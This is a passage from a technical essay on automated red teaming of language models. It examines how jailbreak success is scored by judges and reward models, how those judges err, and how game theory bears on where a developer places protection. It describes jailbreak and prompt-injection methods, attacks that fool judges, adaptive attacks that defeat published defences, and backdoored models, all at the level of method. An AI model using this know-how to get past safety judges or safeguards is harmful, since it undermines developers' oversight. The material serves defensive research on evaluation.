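The remedy made the attacks more varied, but the results in the last column of the table are disappointing. For jailbreaks, the success reward was the average of the classifier score and the goal criterion. An attack could therefore earn half the maximum reward by getting a full classifier score without pursuing the goal, and the attacker usually produced attacks of this kind. The example attacks contributed more to the gain in diversity than the goal criterion did.

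The method worked better for indirect prompt injections, where no general classifier applies and the goal criterion is the only measure of success. The trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained one, and their attacks were nearly as diverse. So training an attacker on a criterion for each goal can work well if the reward doesn't also include a score that is easier to raise.

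Diversity scores are surrogates too. The attacks in the second row of the table look fairly uniform to a human reader, even though their diversity score is four times that of the attacks in the first row.

### Gaps in implicit rewards

Xie and colleagues propose a score that needs no judge. They treat safety training as if it had given the model a reward for each response, and infer the reward from how much more likely the response became:

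r(a, y) = log [ p_D(y | a) / p_ref(y | a) ],

where p_ref is the probability under a reference model, ideally the same model before safety training. They then choose a harmless response y⁺ and a harmful one y⁻, and compute

ReGap(a) = r(a, y⁺) − r(a, y⁻).

The attacker minimises this gap, so S is −ReGap. A negative gap means training has favoured the harmful response over the harmless one for this input. Xie and colleagues call this *reward misspecification* and consider it the main cause of jailbreaks.

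In the test on Vicuna-13b described above, ReGap ranked a successful attack above a failed one 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the compliant opening. However, the test counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The harmless response y⁺ is the model's response to the unmodified request, usually a refusal. Lowering the gap makes that refusal less likely, so the score and the test largely measure the same thing. The attacker built on ReGap also beat a rival when GPT-4 judged the responses, so it finds some real weaknesses.

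Another test has a similar weakness. Xie and colleagues used models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model produce harmful text. The gap was negative for about 20% of requests without the trigger and almost 99% of requests with it. But they had drawn the harmful responses from the same models with the trigger present, which made a negative gap likely from the start. A model's own responses have a positive implicit reward on average, because the average of log(p_D/p_ref) over them is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive whenever p_D and p_ref differ.

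The gap can also miss successful attacks. On Llama 2, it stayed positive for every attacked request, even though at least one of ten attempts avoided a refusal on 10.6% of them. The gap also depends on the reference model. When Xie and colleagues removed that model from the formula, the success rate fell to zero. They think the attack then focused too much on making the harmless response unlikely.

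### A rating of the whole response

Newer attackers tend to score what the defender actually writes:

S(a, D) = E_y[ J(y) ],

where the average is over the defender's possible responses and J(y) is a judge's rating. If J(y) were the true probability that y is harmful, S would be the probability that the attack produces a harmful response. Geisler and colleagues compute the rating by asking a language model whether the response is harmful and setting

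J(y) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)],

where "no" stands for the most likely answer other than "yes". Their attacker samples a few responses at each step, then makes the more harmful ones more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. The compliant opening is a special case, in which the attacker considers one fixed response and always gives it a rating of 1.

With the rest of GCG unchanged, the new score raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. Against a version of Llama 3 with *circuit breakers*, a defence that trains the model to produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. The earlier rates were low partly because the attacker's old score was weak.

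These gains may be overstated, since the same judge guided the attack and scored the results. Geisler and colleagues also adapted projected gradient descent to text, using one judge to guide the attack and another to score it. Attack success still rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but only from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B. Both judges came from the same benchmark, HarmBench, so they may share some errors.

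*ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also scores the full response. Its S is the output of a small model trained to predict the average rating of three larger models, and its attacker outperformed earlier methods on five open models. OpenAI's rubric for GPT-Red's jailbreaks is the same kind of surrogate.

Most of the success rates in this section come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they tell us little about how hard it is to jailbreak current models. Differences between scores on the same model are more informative. Attackers now also try to make agents take actions, such as sending a file or deleting an email. A program can often check whether the action happened, so no judge has to interpret text. This avoids most of the errors a judge would make, but it doesn't measure how much damage the action does.

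#### Attacks that fool the judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how often attacks succeed only because the judge overrates a harmless response. It ran five attacks on four open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that an automated StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful.

Four other judges did little better than chance at telling which of these responses were really harmful. Among responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge, one of the four, rated a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time when the attack was ordinary GCG, and 48% of the time when it was Geisler and colleagues' version, which optimizes against a judge. People also did not find the responses consistently more harmful as the attacks continued to optimize.

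The comparison with a coin flip applies only to responses that had already passed one judge. Judges do better on a mixture that includes plain refusals. But a red-team attacker gives the developer a list of responses that have already passed a judge, so the result is relevant to anyone who trains on such a list.

Best-of-N is an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the best-scoring response. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. Each extra attempt may find a real weakness, but it also gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm.

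The human labels recorded whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would not work still counted as harmful. The judges may therefore have exaggerated the attacks' success even more relative to H than relative to these labels.

### When the judge shares the defender's blind spots

Judges can also miss harm, which is worst when the defender misses it too. Many developers train models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses in place of human raters. If the defender gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, further training will reinforce the answer.

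Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, search for such cases. A language model builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a task and a tactic, and also writes one harmful and one safe response. A judge rates the defender's own response from 0 to 5, while the reward model scores the two prepared responses. This shows whether the attack has exposed a fault in the defender, in the reward model or in both. The system then uses successful ingredients more often, by changing each one's weight w to

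w × [1 + 0.2 × (judge's rating)/5 + 0.2 × min((reward model's score)/40, 1)],

up to a cap. A high score from the reward model thus increases the weight, which steers the search towards harm that the developer's own training would reward.

The defender was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model was built on a Qwen3 model. In the first round, 63.5% of attacks exposed a fault. Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model before using it to retrain the defender, because its faults would have misled the training. In a second round, 4.3% of attacks exposed a fault.

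Some evidence suggests that repairing the reward model helped. With 3,000 attacks and the original reward model, the retrained defender answered 86% of HarmBench requests safely. The rate rose to 91% with a repaired reward model and only 2,000 attacks.

The 4.3% is harder to interpret because both rounds built their attacks from the same set of ingredients and used the same judge. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability limits what their system can find. They checked the judge on 100 responses from the first round. Three security researchers agreed with every "safe" rating and about 96% of the "unsafe" ones, and a second judge model's ratings matched at least 97% of each.

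This is good evidence that the judge was right about most first-round responses, but it can't rule out a small blind spot. Even if all 100 ratings had been "safe", finding no mistakes would still be compatible with an error rate of about 3%, which is not small compared with 4.3%. Another filter, ShieldGemma, had already removed attacks that did not look harmful enough, possibly including the best-disguised ones.

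Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that every other judge had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those responses would have been about the same as it was overall. Some requests produced near-unanimous verdicts that people disagreed with. Adding judges therefore helps less than expected, especially if they are similar models with similar training.

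### False positives and false negatives

When a judge marks a harmless response as a successful attack, the developer may waste effort fixing a problem that does not exist, or teach the defender to refuse requests it should answer. But the response is on her list of successful attacks, so she can discover the mistake by reading it.

When a judge mistakes a harmful response for a safe one, the attacker gets no reward and moves on, the defender learns nothing from the attack, and the low success rate makes the defender look safe. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of responses could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. When harmful responses were altered to deceive the judges, some judges classified all of them as safe. A defender trained to satisfy such a judge may learn to give harmful answers in a style that the judge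 misses.

During a search, false positives can hide harm as well, by drawing the attacker towards harmless responses that the judge overrates.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 1% of responses are truly harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. By the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues given earlier, the measured success rate is

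0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85%.

The measured rate is almost six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged responses are harmful. If the developer then reduces the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.1%.

She could try to correct for this by solving the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

But the answer depends heavily on the false positive rate (FPR). If she assumes it is 4% when it is really 5%, she will calculate a true rate of 2.2%, and if she assumes 6%, she will get a negative number. A success rate as low as the 0.05% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 is possible only if the judge wrongly flags at most about one in 2,000 harmless responses.

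*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. In the example, this gives 5.85% × 15.4% = 0.9%. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed, so the result tends to be too low.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's error will be counted as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, 100 attempts against a perfectly safe model have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. This is why *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that the attack worked.

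### Comparing success rates between studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. The comparison of 392 responses with one, described earlier, makes the same mistake.

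Jailbreak success rates can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna, a jailbreak that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 attempts, while the nested-fiction jailbreak succeeded on 32% with one. When each was allowed up to five attempts, rewriting fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%. The rewriting method was also given one starting point instead of five, which may explain part of the change.

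A change in settings can also look like a change in safety. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 under 49 settings that control how random its responses are. The success rate for a single attempt stayed around 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none before, and a small chance on each attempt makes at least one success likely over 49 attempts.

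The requests themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely used set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, would clearly not break it for two, and was debatable for the other seven. The study that introduced the set reported attack success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

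Since a judge's errors can differ between attacks as well as between defenders, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its accuracy separately for each. They also suggest that anyone who scores a new jailbreak by the best of K attempts should compare it with sending the plain request K times.

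## The defender as first mover in a security game

A developer with a list of successful attacks can't defend against all of them equally well, because training time is limited and each new safeguard may make the model refuse more harmless requests. She has to choose which kinds of attack to prioritize. Once she releases the model, attackers can study it before deciding how to attack.

A security game in which the defender moves first is a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. Unlike a player in a Nash equilibrium, the leader doesn't have to take the other player's strategy as given, because her choice changes what the follower wants to do.

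### How far a release is a commitment

Open-weight models fit this description best, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer can't take them back. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that nobody can patch jailbreaks in such a model once its developer no longer hosts it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the risks as irreversible after release.

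Attackers do much better when they can adapt to a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

If the developer hosts the model herself, she can also respond to attackers. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that the order of play depends on which side updates faster. In one of its examples, a spam filter stays the same for months and spammers write emails that get past it, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. But if the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead and need emails that will still work after the filter reacts. By the same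 reasoning, a developer who patches jailbreaks within hours is less of a leader than one who changes her model twice a year.

Within a single conversation, either side can also be treated as the first mover. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker moves first, because the model receives the prompt before it answers. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) makes the defender the leader in each round, because the attacker reads the defender's answer before writing the next prompt. When the defender's move is the release of a whole model, the defender moves first, because the release includes how the model responds to every possible prompt.

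### Why committing first can help

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) uses a small game to show the value of commitment. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, because her payoff from a is one higher than from b whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to a is c, so the leader gets 1.

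Now suppose the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b. The follower expects 0.5 from either c or d. If he plays d, she gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 2.5.

The leader gets a higher payoff from a than from b whatever the follower does, but the follower only wants to play d if there is a good chance that the leader will play b. Without a commitment, the leader would be tempted to switch to a, and the follower would expect this and play c.

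The coin toss leaves the follower indifferent between c and d, and if he played c, the leader would get only 0.5. A **strong Stackelberg equilibrium** assumes that he breaks such ties in her favour. The assumption makes little difference in this game, because she can play b 51% of the time, which makes d strictly better for him and still gives her 2.49. Under this assumption, a leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because she could always commit to her Nash strategy.

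### Targets, coverage and payoffs

In a **security game**, the attacker chooses one of several targets, and the defender has a limited number of guards or other resources to protect them. Write c_i for the probability that she covers target i. If the attacker chooses that target, her expected payoff is

c_i × (her payoff if the target is covered) + (1 − c_i) × (her payoff if it is uncovered).

The attacker's expected payoff is calculated the same way, using his own two payoffs for the target. Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but his gain doesn't have to equal her loss. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that police at Los Angeles airport began planning patrols with such a game in 2007, using payoffs based on consultation with safety experts, and kept the system for about ten years.

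For a language model, the targets could be families of attack, such as attempts to extract private data. The coverage of a family is the probability that the model withstands an attack from it. The defender's payoffs come from the true harm H, and the red-team attacker's come from the surrogate score S.

Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the leader has to know the follower's payoffs to work out her best commitment, while the follower only needs to see what she committed to. In automated red teaming, the developer chose S herself, so she knows the payoffs of the attacker she built. But she still has to estimate what real adversaries want, and plan for the possibility that her estimates are wrong.

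### Whose payoffs decide where protection goes

A cautious defender could choose her coverage to minimise the attacker's best payoff (a minimax strategy) or to maximise her own worst payoff (a maximin strategy). In a zero-sum game, both approaches give the same answer as Nash equilibrium and strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but in security games the two strategies can differ.

Korzhyk and colleagues show this with three targets and one guard. All payoffs not in the table are zero.

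| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender's payoff if the attacked target is covered** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Attacker's payoff if the attacked target is uncovered** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker values all three targets equally, so the minimax strategy covers each with probability 1/3. This guarantees the defender a payoff of only 1/3, which is what she gets if he attacks target 1.

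To maximise her worst expected payoff, the defender makes her expected payoff the same at every target, so c₁ = 2c₂ = 3c₃. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the coverage is (6/11, 3/11, 2/11). Her expected payoff is 6/11, or about 0.55, wherever the attacker strikes.

At a Nash equilibrium, however, the defender covers the targets equally. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in any security game where the attacker chooses one target, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly her minimax strategies, so her own payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 do not affect her coverage.

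The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. This leaves the defender's equilibrium strategies unchanged but changes how often the attacker chooses each target. In the original game, the attacker must attack the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, because with any other mixture the defender would want to move the guard. Her priorities therefore affect where he attacks, but not where she puts the guard.

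Committing first often makes no difference to the defender's coverage. If she can always choose to cover fewer targets than a resource allows, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. This condition holds when each resource covers one target. In that case, her best coverage is also unique, unless the attacker's payoff from some covered target equals his equilibrium payoff.

The condition matters when one resource has to cover several targets at once. In another of the paper's examples, a guard must protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If she commits to covering the first pair only half the time, target 1 stays attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and her payoff is 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, she always covers the first pair, he attacks target 2, and her payoff is −2.

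For automated red teaming, the theorem means that a surrogate attacker can determine where protection goes. If the attacker maximises S and both sides reach equilibrium, the defender's coverage minimises the highest score available to the attacker, even if the defender cares only about H. The guard in the shop example who learned to stand by the gum shelf is one case. If the attacker's score underrates a family of attacks, the developer's concern about that family doesn't increase protection against it.

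### An example with two families of attack

Suppose one family of attacks makes a model leak private data, and another makes it insult the user. A successful leak does 8 units of harm and a successful insult does 2. But the judge is better at detecting insults, so it scores a successful leak at 4 and a successful insult at 6. The developer has one unit of protection to divide between the families. If she covers leaks with probability c, she covers insults with probability 1 − c. A blocked attack scores zero and does no harm.

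The surrogate attacker expects a score of 4(1 − c) from a leak and 6c from an insult. The developer minimises the higher of the two by making them equal:

4(1 − c) = 6c, so c = 0.4.

The defender therefore covers leaks with probability 0.4 and insults with probability 0.6, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 2.4 from either. The expected harm is 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 from a leak and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from an insult.

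If the tie goes the developer's way, the attacker attempts an insult and she sees a loss of 0.8. A real adversary who wants to do as much harm as possible will attempt a leak and inflict 4.8. To protect against that adversary, she should equalise the harm instead:

8(1 − c) = 2c, so c = 0.8.

With 0.8 on leaks and 0.2 on insults, the expected harm is 1.6 from either family. The exploitability of the defender trained against the surrogate is 3.2, the difference between 4.8 and 1.6. The table also includes an equal split.

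| Protection (leaks, insults) | Expected score (leak, insult) | Expected harm (leak, insult) | Harm seen in red teaming | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4, 0.6** | 2.4, 2.4 | 4.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| **0.5, 0.5** | 2, 3 | 4, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **0.8, 0.2** | 0.8, 4.8 | 1.6, 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The defenders rank in opposite orders in the last two columns, so a developer who chose the one with the lowest harm in red teaming would choose the one that allows the most harm after release. This happens because the surrogate attacker attempts insults. The fourth column already shows the true harm of the attacks she sees, so measuring harm more accurately wouldn't help her. She would do better to divide protection equally, without any red teaming, than to train to equilibrium against the surrogate attacker.

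This also explains why a developer who cares about H would still choose 0.4 when facing the surrogate attacker. Protecting leaks any less would make the attacker switch to them, and protecting them any more would leave less protection against insults, which this attacker does attempt.

The harm of 0.8 is also fragile to small changes in coverage. If the developer covers leaks with probability 0.41, the attacker strictly prefers insults and the harm is 0.82. At 0.39, the attacker strictly prefers leaks and the harm is 4.88. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this kind of fragility is typical when the leader's best commitment is random, except in zero-sum games. A small change in training could therefore raise the measured harm sixfold, though this would at least alert the developer to the leaks.

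She might not get that warning if both sides reach a Nash equilibrium. In that case, the attacker attempts leaks 20% of the time and insults 80% of the time, and the average harm is

0.2 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6.

This equals the worst harm under the best split, so the developer could easily conclude that her defender is as good as possible. Trying other splits wouldn't reveal her mistake, because every split gives an average harm of 1.6 against that mixture of attacks.

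#### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The best split is calculated for an adversary who wants to maximise harm, but real adversaries may want something else. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which preparing for the worst case leaves the defender worse off. If target 1 is attacked, she loses 0 if she covers it and 1 if she doesn't. If target 2 is attacked, she loses 2 if she covers it and 3 if she doesn't. With one guard, she can limit her worst loss to 2 by covering target 2.

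But this attacker always prefers target 1, because it is worth at least 2 to him even when guarded, and target 2 is never worth more than 1. The defender therefore loses nothing if she guards target 1 and loses 1 if she guards target 2. A developer who knows that criminals mainly want to steal money could likewise improve on a defence designed against the greatest possible harm. But if she is wrong about what they want, she may be in the same position as the developer who trusted the surrogate.

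### Attackers who use several attacks

These results assume that the attacker chooses one target. If it can attack several, the defender's own payoffs can affect her coverage even in a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the red-team attacker in the example always attempts both a leak and an insult. The developer now sees the harm from both families. Each unit of protection prevents 8 units of harm from leaks or 2 from insults, so she puts all of her protection into leaks. An adversary limited to one attack can then do at most 2 units of harm, by attempting an insult. This is close to the best possible 1.6 and much better than 4.8.

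This is a reason to have attackers report varied attacks, as Beutel and colleagues try to do, and not just the highest-scoring ones. But the variety helps only if someone weighs the attacks by the harm they do. A developer who weighed them by S would put all her protection into blocking insults, and leaks would still do the full 8 units of harm.

Commitment also becomes more valuable when real adversaries can attack several targets. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with three targets, one guard and an attacker who can hit two targets at once. If target 1 is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. For each of the other targets, she loses 3 if it is attacked while uncovered and nothing if it is covered.

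When both players move at once, the defender never covers target 1, because covering it would save her only 1. The attacker always hits it, and her expected loss is 12.5. If she can commit first, she covers target 1 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. An attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour then hits only the other two targets, and her expected loss falls to 5.

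Protecting target 1 is worthwhile because it deters attacks, even though it barely reduces the damage from an attack that happens. A developer who retrains only on the attacks she has just seen may miss this benefit, since the deterred attacks won't be among them.

How often the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy depends heavily on the number of attacks. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack, the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in about 94% of games or more, even when each guard had to cover several targets together. With two or three attacks, the Stackelberg strategy was often not a Nash strategy.

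### Where the analogy with model training is weak

Airport police have a fixed number of patrols, but a developer can often add protection by training for longer. Users' tolerance for needless refusals may be the tighter limit. If a safeguard also blocks harmless requests, more protection against leaks might reduce helpfulness rather than protection against insults.

Repeated attempts also matter more for language models than for airports. Police who catch an attacker at an airport can arrest him, while someone whose jailbreak fails can often try again. A defender that withstands 80% of attempts has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten independent tries. Coverage that would deter an airport attacker may do little to deter someone who automates jailbreak attempts, unless the developer also detects and bans him.

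An airport has a known set of terminals to protect, but the set of attack families changes as people invent new kinds of jailbreak and combine old ones. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques and estimated that they could be combined into more than 100 million distinct attacks. Whoever sorts the attacks therefore partly chooses the families in the security game, and a developer can't deliberately assign protection to a family she doesn't know exists.

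#### Protection can spread between families

In a security game, a guard at one terminal doesn't protect the others, but training a model against one kind of attack can help it resist another. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. The defence rejected 96.58% of attacks on average when trained on undisguised harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and GCG attacks, compared with 96.44% when trained on the undisguised requests alone and 97.18% when trained only on GCG attacks.

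To include this effect in the two-family example, suppose that a fraction s of the protection for each family carries over to the other. The probability of success falls from 1 − c to (1 − s)(1 − c) for a leak and from c to (1 − s)c for an insult. Every score and every harm is multiplied by 1 − s, so the surrogate still leads the developer to choose 0.4, and the best choice is still 0.8. If s is one half, the worst harm is 2.4 with the surrogate's split and 0.8 with the best one. Carry-over therefore reduces the harm from a poor surrogate, but if it is incomplete and equally strong in both directions, the surrogate's split still results in three times the worst harm of the best split.

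The experiment in *AttentionSwitch* covered different ways of disguising or delivering a harmful request. Protection may carry over less well between kinds of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that it took about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that the gap exists partly because some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one category of request.

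Timm and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two versions of xAI's Grok. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning ones that succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. With expert guidance, they found ten for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), they found a similar number or more on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. They found no universal jailbreaks in any area for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so these tests can't show whether those models are protected unevenly. The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which a real adversary could use after release.

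## Planning for an attacker whose payoffs were estimated wrongly

The developer in the example of leaks and insults planned for an attacker who wanted whatever the judge rewarded. A real adversary with other aims then did six times the harm she had measured. She could have planned for a range of attackers instead, and the range she needs depends on how wrong her estimate of their payoffs is. Even with an exact estimate, she would not know how an attacker chooses between options that are worth the same to him.

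### Ties

At the surrogate's split, where the developer covers leaks with probability 0.4, the harm is 0.8 or 4.8 depending on how the attacker breaks the tie. The developer's assumption about ties therefore determines whether this commitment looks very good or very bad to her.

Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, defines a value for each assumption. Write x for the leader's commitment, BR(x) for the set of the follower's best responses to it, and u_L for the leader's payoff. Then

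optimistic value = max_x max_{j ∈ BR(x)} u_L(x, j),

pessimistic value = sup_x min_{j ∈ BR(x)} u_L(x, j).

The optimistic value is what the leader gets in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The "sup" in the pessimistic value is a level she can approach as closely as she likes but may never reach, so a pessimistic equilibrium need not exist. For example, if the attacker breaks ties against the developer, covering leaks with probability 0.401 results in harm of 0.802, and 0.4001 results in 0.8002. The harm keeps falling as the probability approaches 0.4 from above but jumps to 4.8 at 0.4 itself, so the developer has no best choice.

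*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual defence of assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which is that she can often break the tie herself by changing her commitment slightly. This does not work in every game. In an example from *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023), the leader has only one action, so she cannot influence the follower's choice between two actions that are worth the same to him but give her payoffs of 0 and 1.

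*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) offers another argument for optimism, which is that a single indifferent follower might reasonably do the leader a favour, since he loses nothing by it. But it also argues that when there are several followers, the equilibrium that is best for the leader may leave some of them worse off than necessary without benefiting the others, and she should not expect them to choose it. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) add that favourable tie-breaking is unintuitive between adversaries, and that the arguments for it rely on an attacker who maximises his payoff precisely.

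An attacker who only approximately maximises his score can undo the small change that was meant to resolve the tie. At 0.401, the surrogate attacker loses only 0.01 in score by leaking data instead of insulting the user, but the harm rises from 0.80 to 4.79. Bulinski and colleagues show that in almost all games the leader can get close to the optimistic value even if ties go against her. But if her best commitment is unstable and she moves too close to it, a follower who accepts a slightly lower payoff can hurt her badly.

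Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, give an extreme case. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader plays b** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

The follower always does slightly better with d, so a leader who trusts him to maximise his payoff plays b and expects 1.1. If he plays c by mistake, he loses 0.1 and she gets −99. Under a common model of imperfect choice, with its parameter estimated from experiments on people, he would play c about 32% of the time. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, she averages 0.5 when he plays c and 1 when he plays d.

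### Allowing for responses that are almost best

Gan and colleagues build this caution into the definition of the equilibrium. They scale both players' payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and choose an allowance δ greater than zero. The follower may then play any action whose payoff is less than δ below his best:

BR_δ(x) = { j : u_F(x, j) > max_k u_F(x, k) − δ },

where u_F is the follower's payoff. In a **δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium**, the leader chooses the commitment that maximises her worst payoff over this set:

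max_x min_{j ∈ BR_δ(x)} u_L(x, j).

The definition applies no matter why the follower falls short of his best. The leader may have estimated his payoffs wrongly, he may misread her commitment, or he may stop searching too early, as an automated attacker with a limited budget does.

A robust equilibrium exists in every game because the definition uses a strict inequality. Suppose the leader gets 1 if the follower plays d and 0 if he plays c, and that her best commitment makes c exactly δ worse for him than d. With ">", the set excludes c and she gets 1, but with "≥", it includes c and she gets 0. She could then make c slightly worse for him by playing some other action with a tiny probability, but a smaller probability would always be better, so she would have no best choice, like the pessimistic leader.

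### The inducibility gap

How much the leader loses by being robust depends on how firmly she can steer the follower. The **inducibility gap**, Δ, is the largest number for which she can make each of his actions, taken one at a time, better for him than every other action by at least Δ. In symbols, every action j needs a commitment x^j with

u_F(x^j, j) ≥ max_{k≠j} u_F(x^j, k) + Δ.

(Gan and colleagues also give a formula for Δ with the maximum over commitments on the outside. This would require a single commitment to make every action the favourite at once, so the order of the maximum and minimum needs to be reversed.)

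In the two-family example, the highest score is 6, so dividing by 6 puts the surrogate attacker's payoffs on the right scale. A successful leak is then worth 2/3 and a successful insult 1. If the developer puts all her protection into leaks, the attacker prefers insults by 1. If she puts it all into insults, he prefers leaks by 2/3. The gap Δ is the smaller of these two margins, 2/3.

If δ is less than Δ, the leader's robust payoff is at most δ/Δ below her payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Gan and colleagues prove this by constructing a commitment that achieves it:

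1. Let x* be the leader's commitment in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium and j* the follower's response. Against x*, action j* is at least as good for him as any other.
2. By the definition of Δ, some commitment x^{j*} makes j* better for him than every other action by at least Δ.
3. The leader plays x* with probability 1 − δ/Δ and x^{j*} with probability δ/Δ. Averaging the two margins, j* is now better than every other action by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ.
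4. Every other action is therefore at least δ worse than his best, so BR_δ contains only j*, and he plays it.
5. The leader gets her equilibrium payoff with probability 1 − δ/Δ and at least 0 otherwise. Since her equilibrium payoff is at most 1, she loses at most δ/Δ.

With δ at 0.1, the developer in the example would keep her old split with probability 0.85 and put all her protection into leaks with probability 0.15, so she would cover leaks with probability 0.49 overall. The theorem limits her loss to 0.15 on a scale where 1 stands for 8 units of harm. The harm can therefore rise from 0.8 to at most 2.0, though here it rises only to 0.98.

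The condition that δ is less than Δ matters. In another of the paper's games, the leader's guaranteed payoff drops from 1 to 0.8 as soon as δ exceeds Δ.

### From payoff errors to near-best responses

A developer who plans with a surrogate has assumed payoffs u for the attacker, while the real adversary has payoffs v. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every combination of a defence and an attack. They then differ by at most ε for any random mixture of defences too. If the adversary's best response to commitment x is k, then for any other attack j,

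u(x, k) ≥ v(x, k) − ε ≥ v(x, j) − ε ≥ u(x, j) − 2ε.

The real adversary's choice is within 2ε of the best one under the payoffs the developer assumed, so an allowance δ just above 2ε covers it. If δ is also below Δ, planning with this allowance lowers the developer's payoff by at most δ/Δ compared with what she would have expected against the surrogate attacker.

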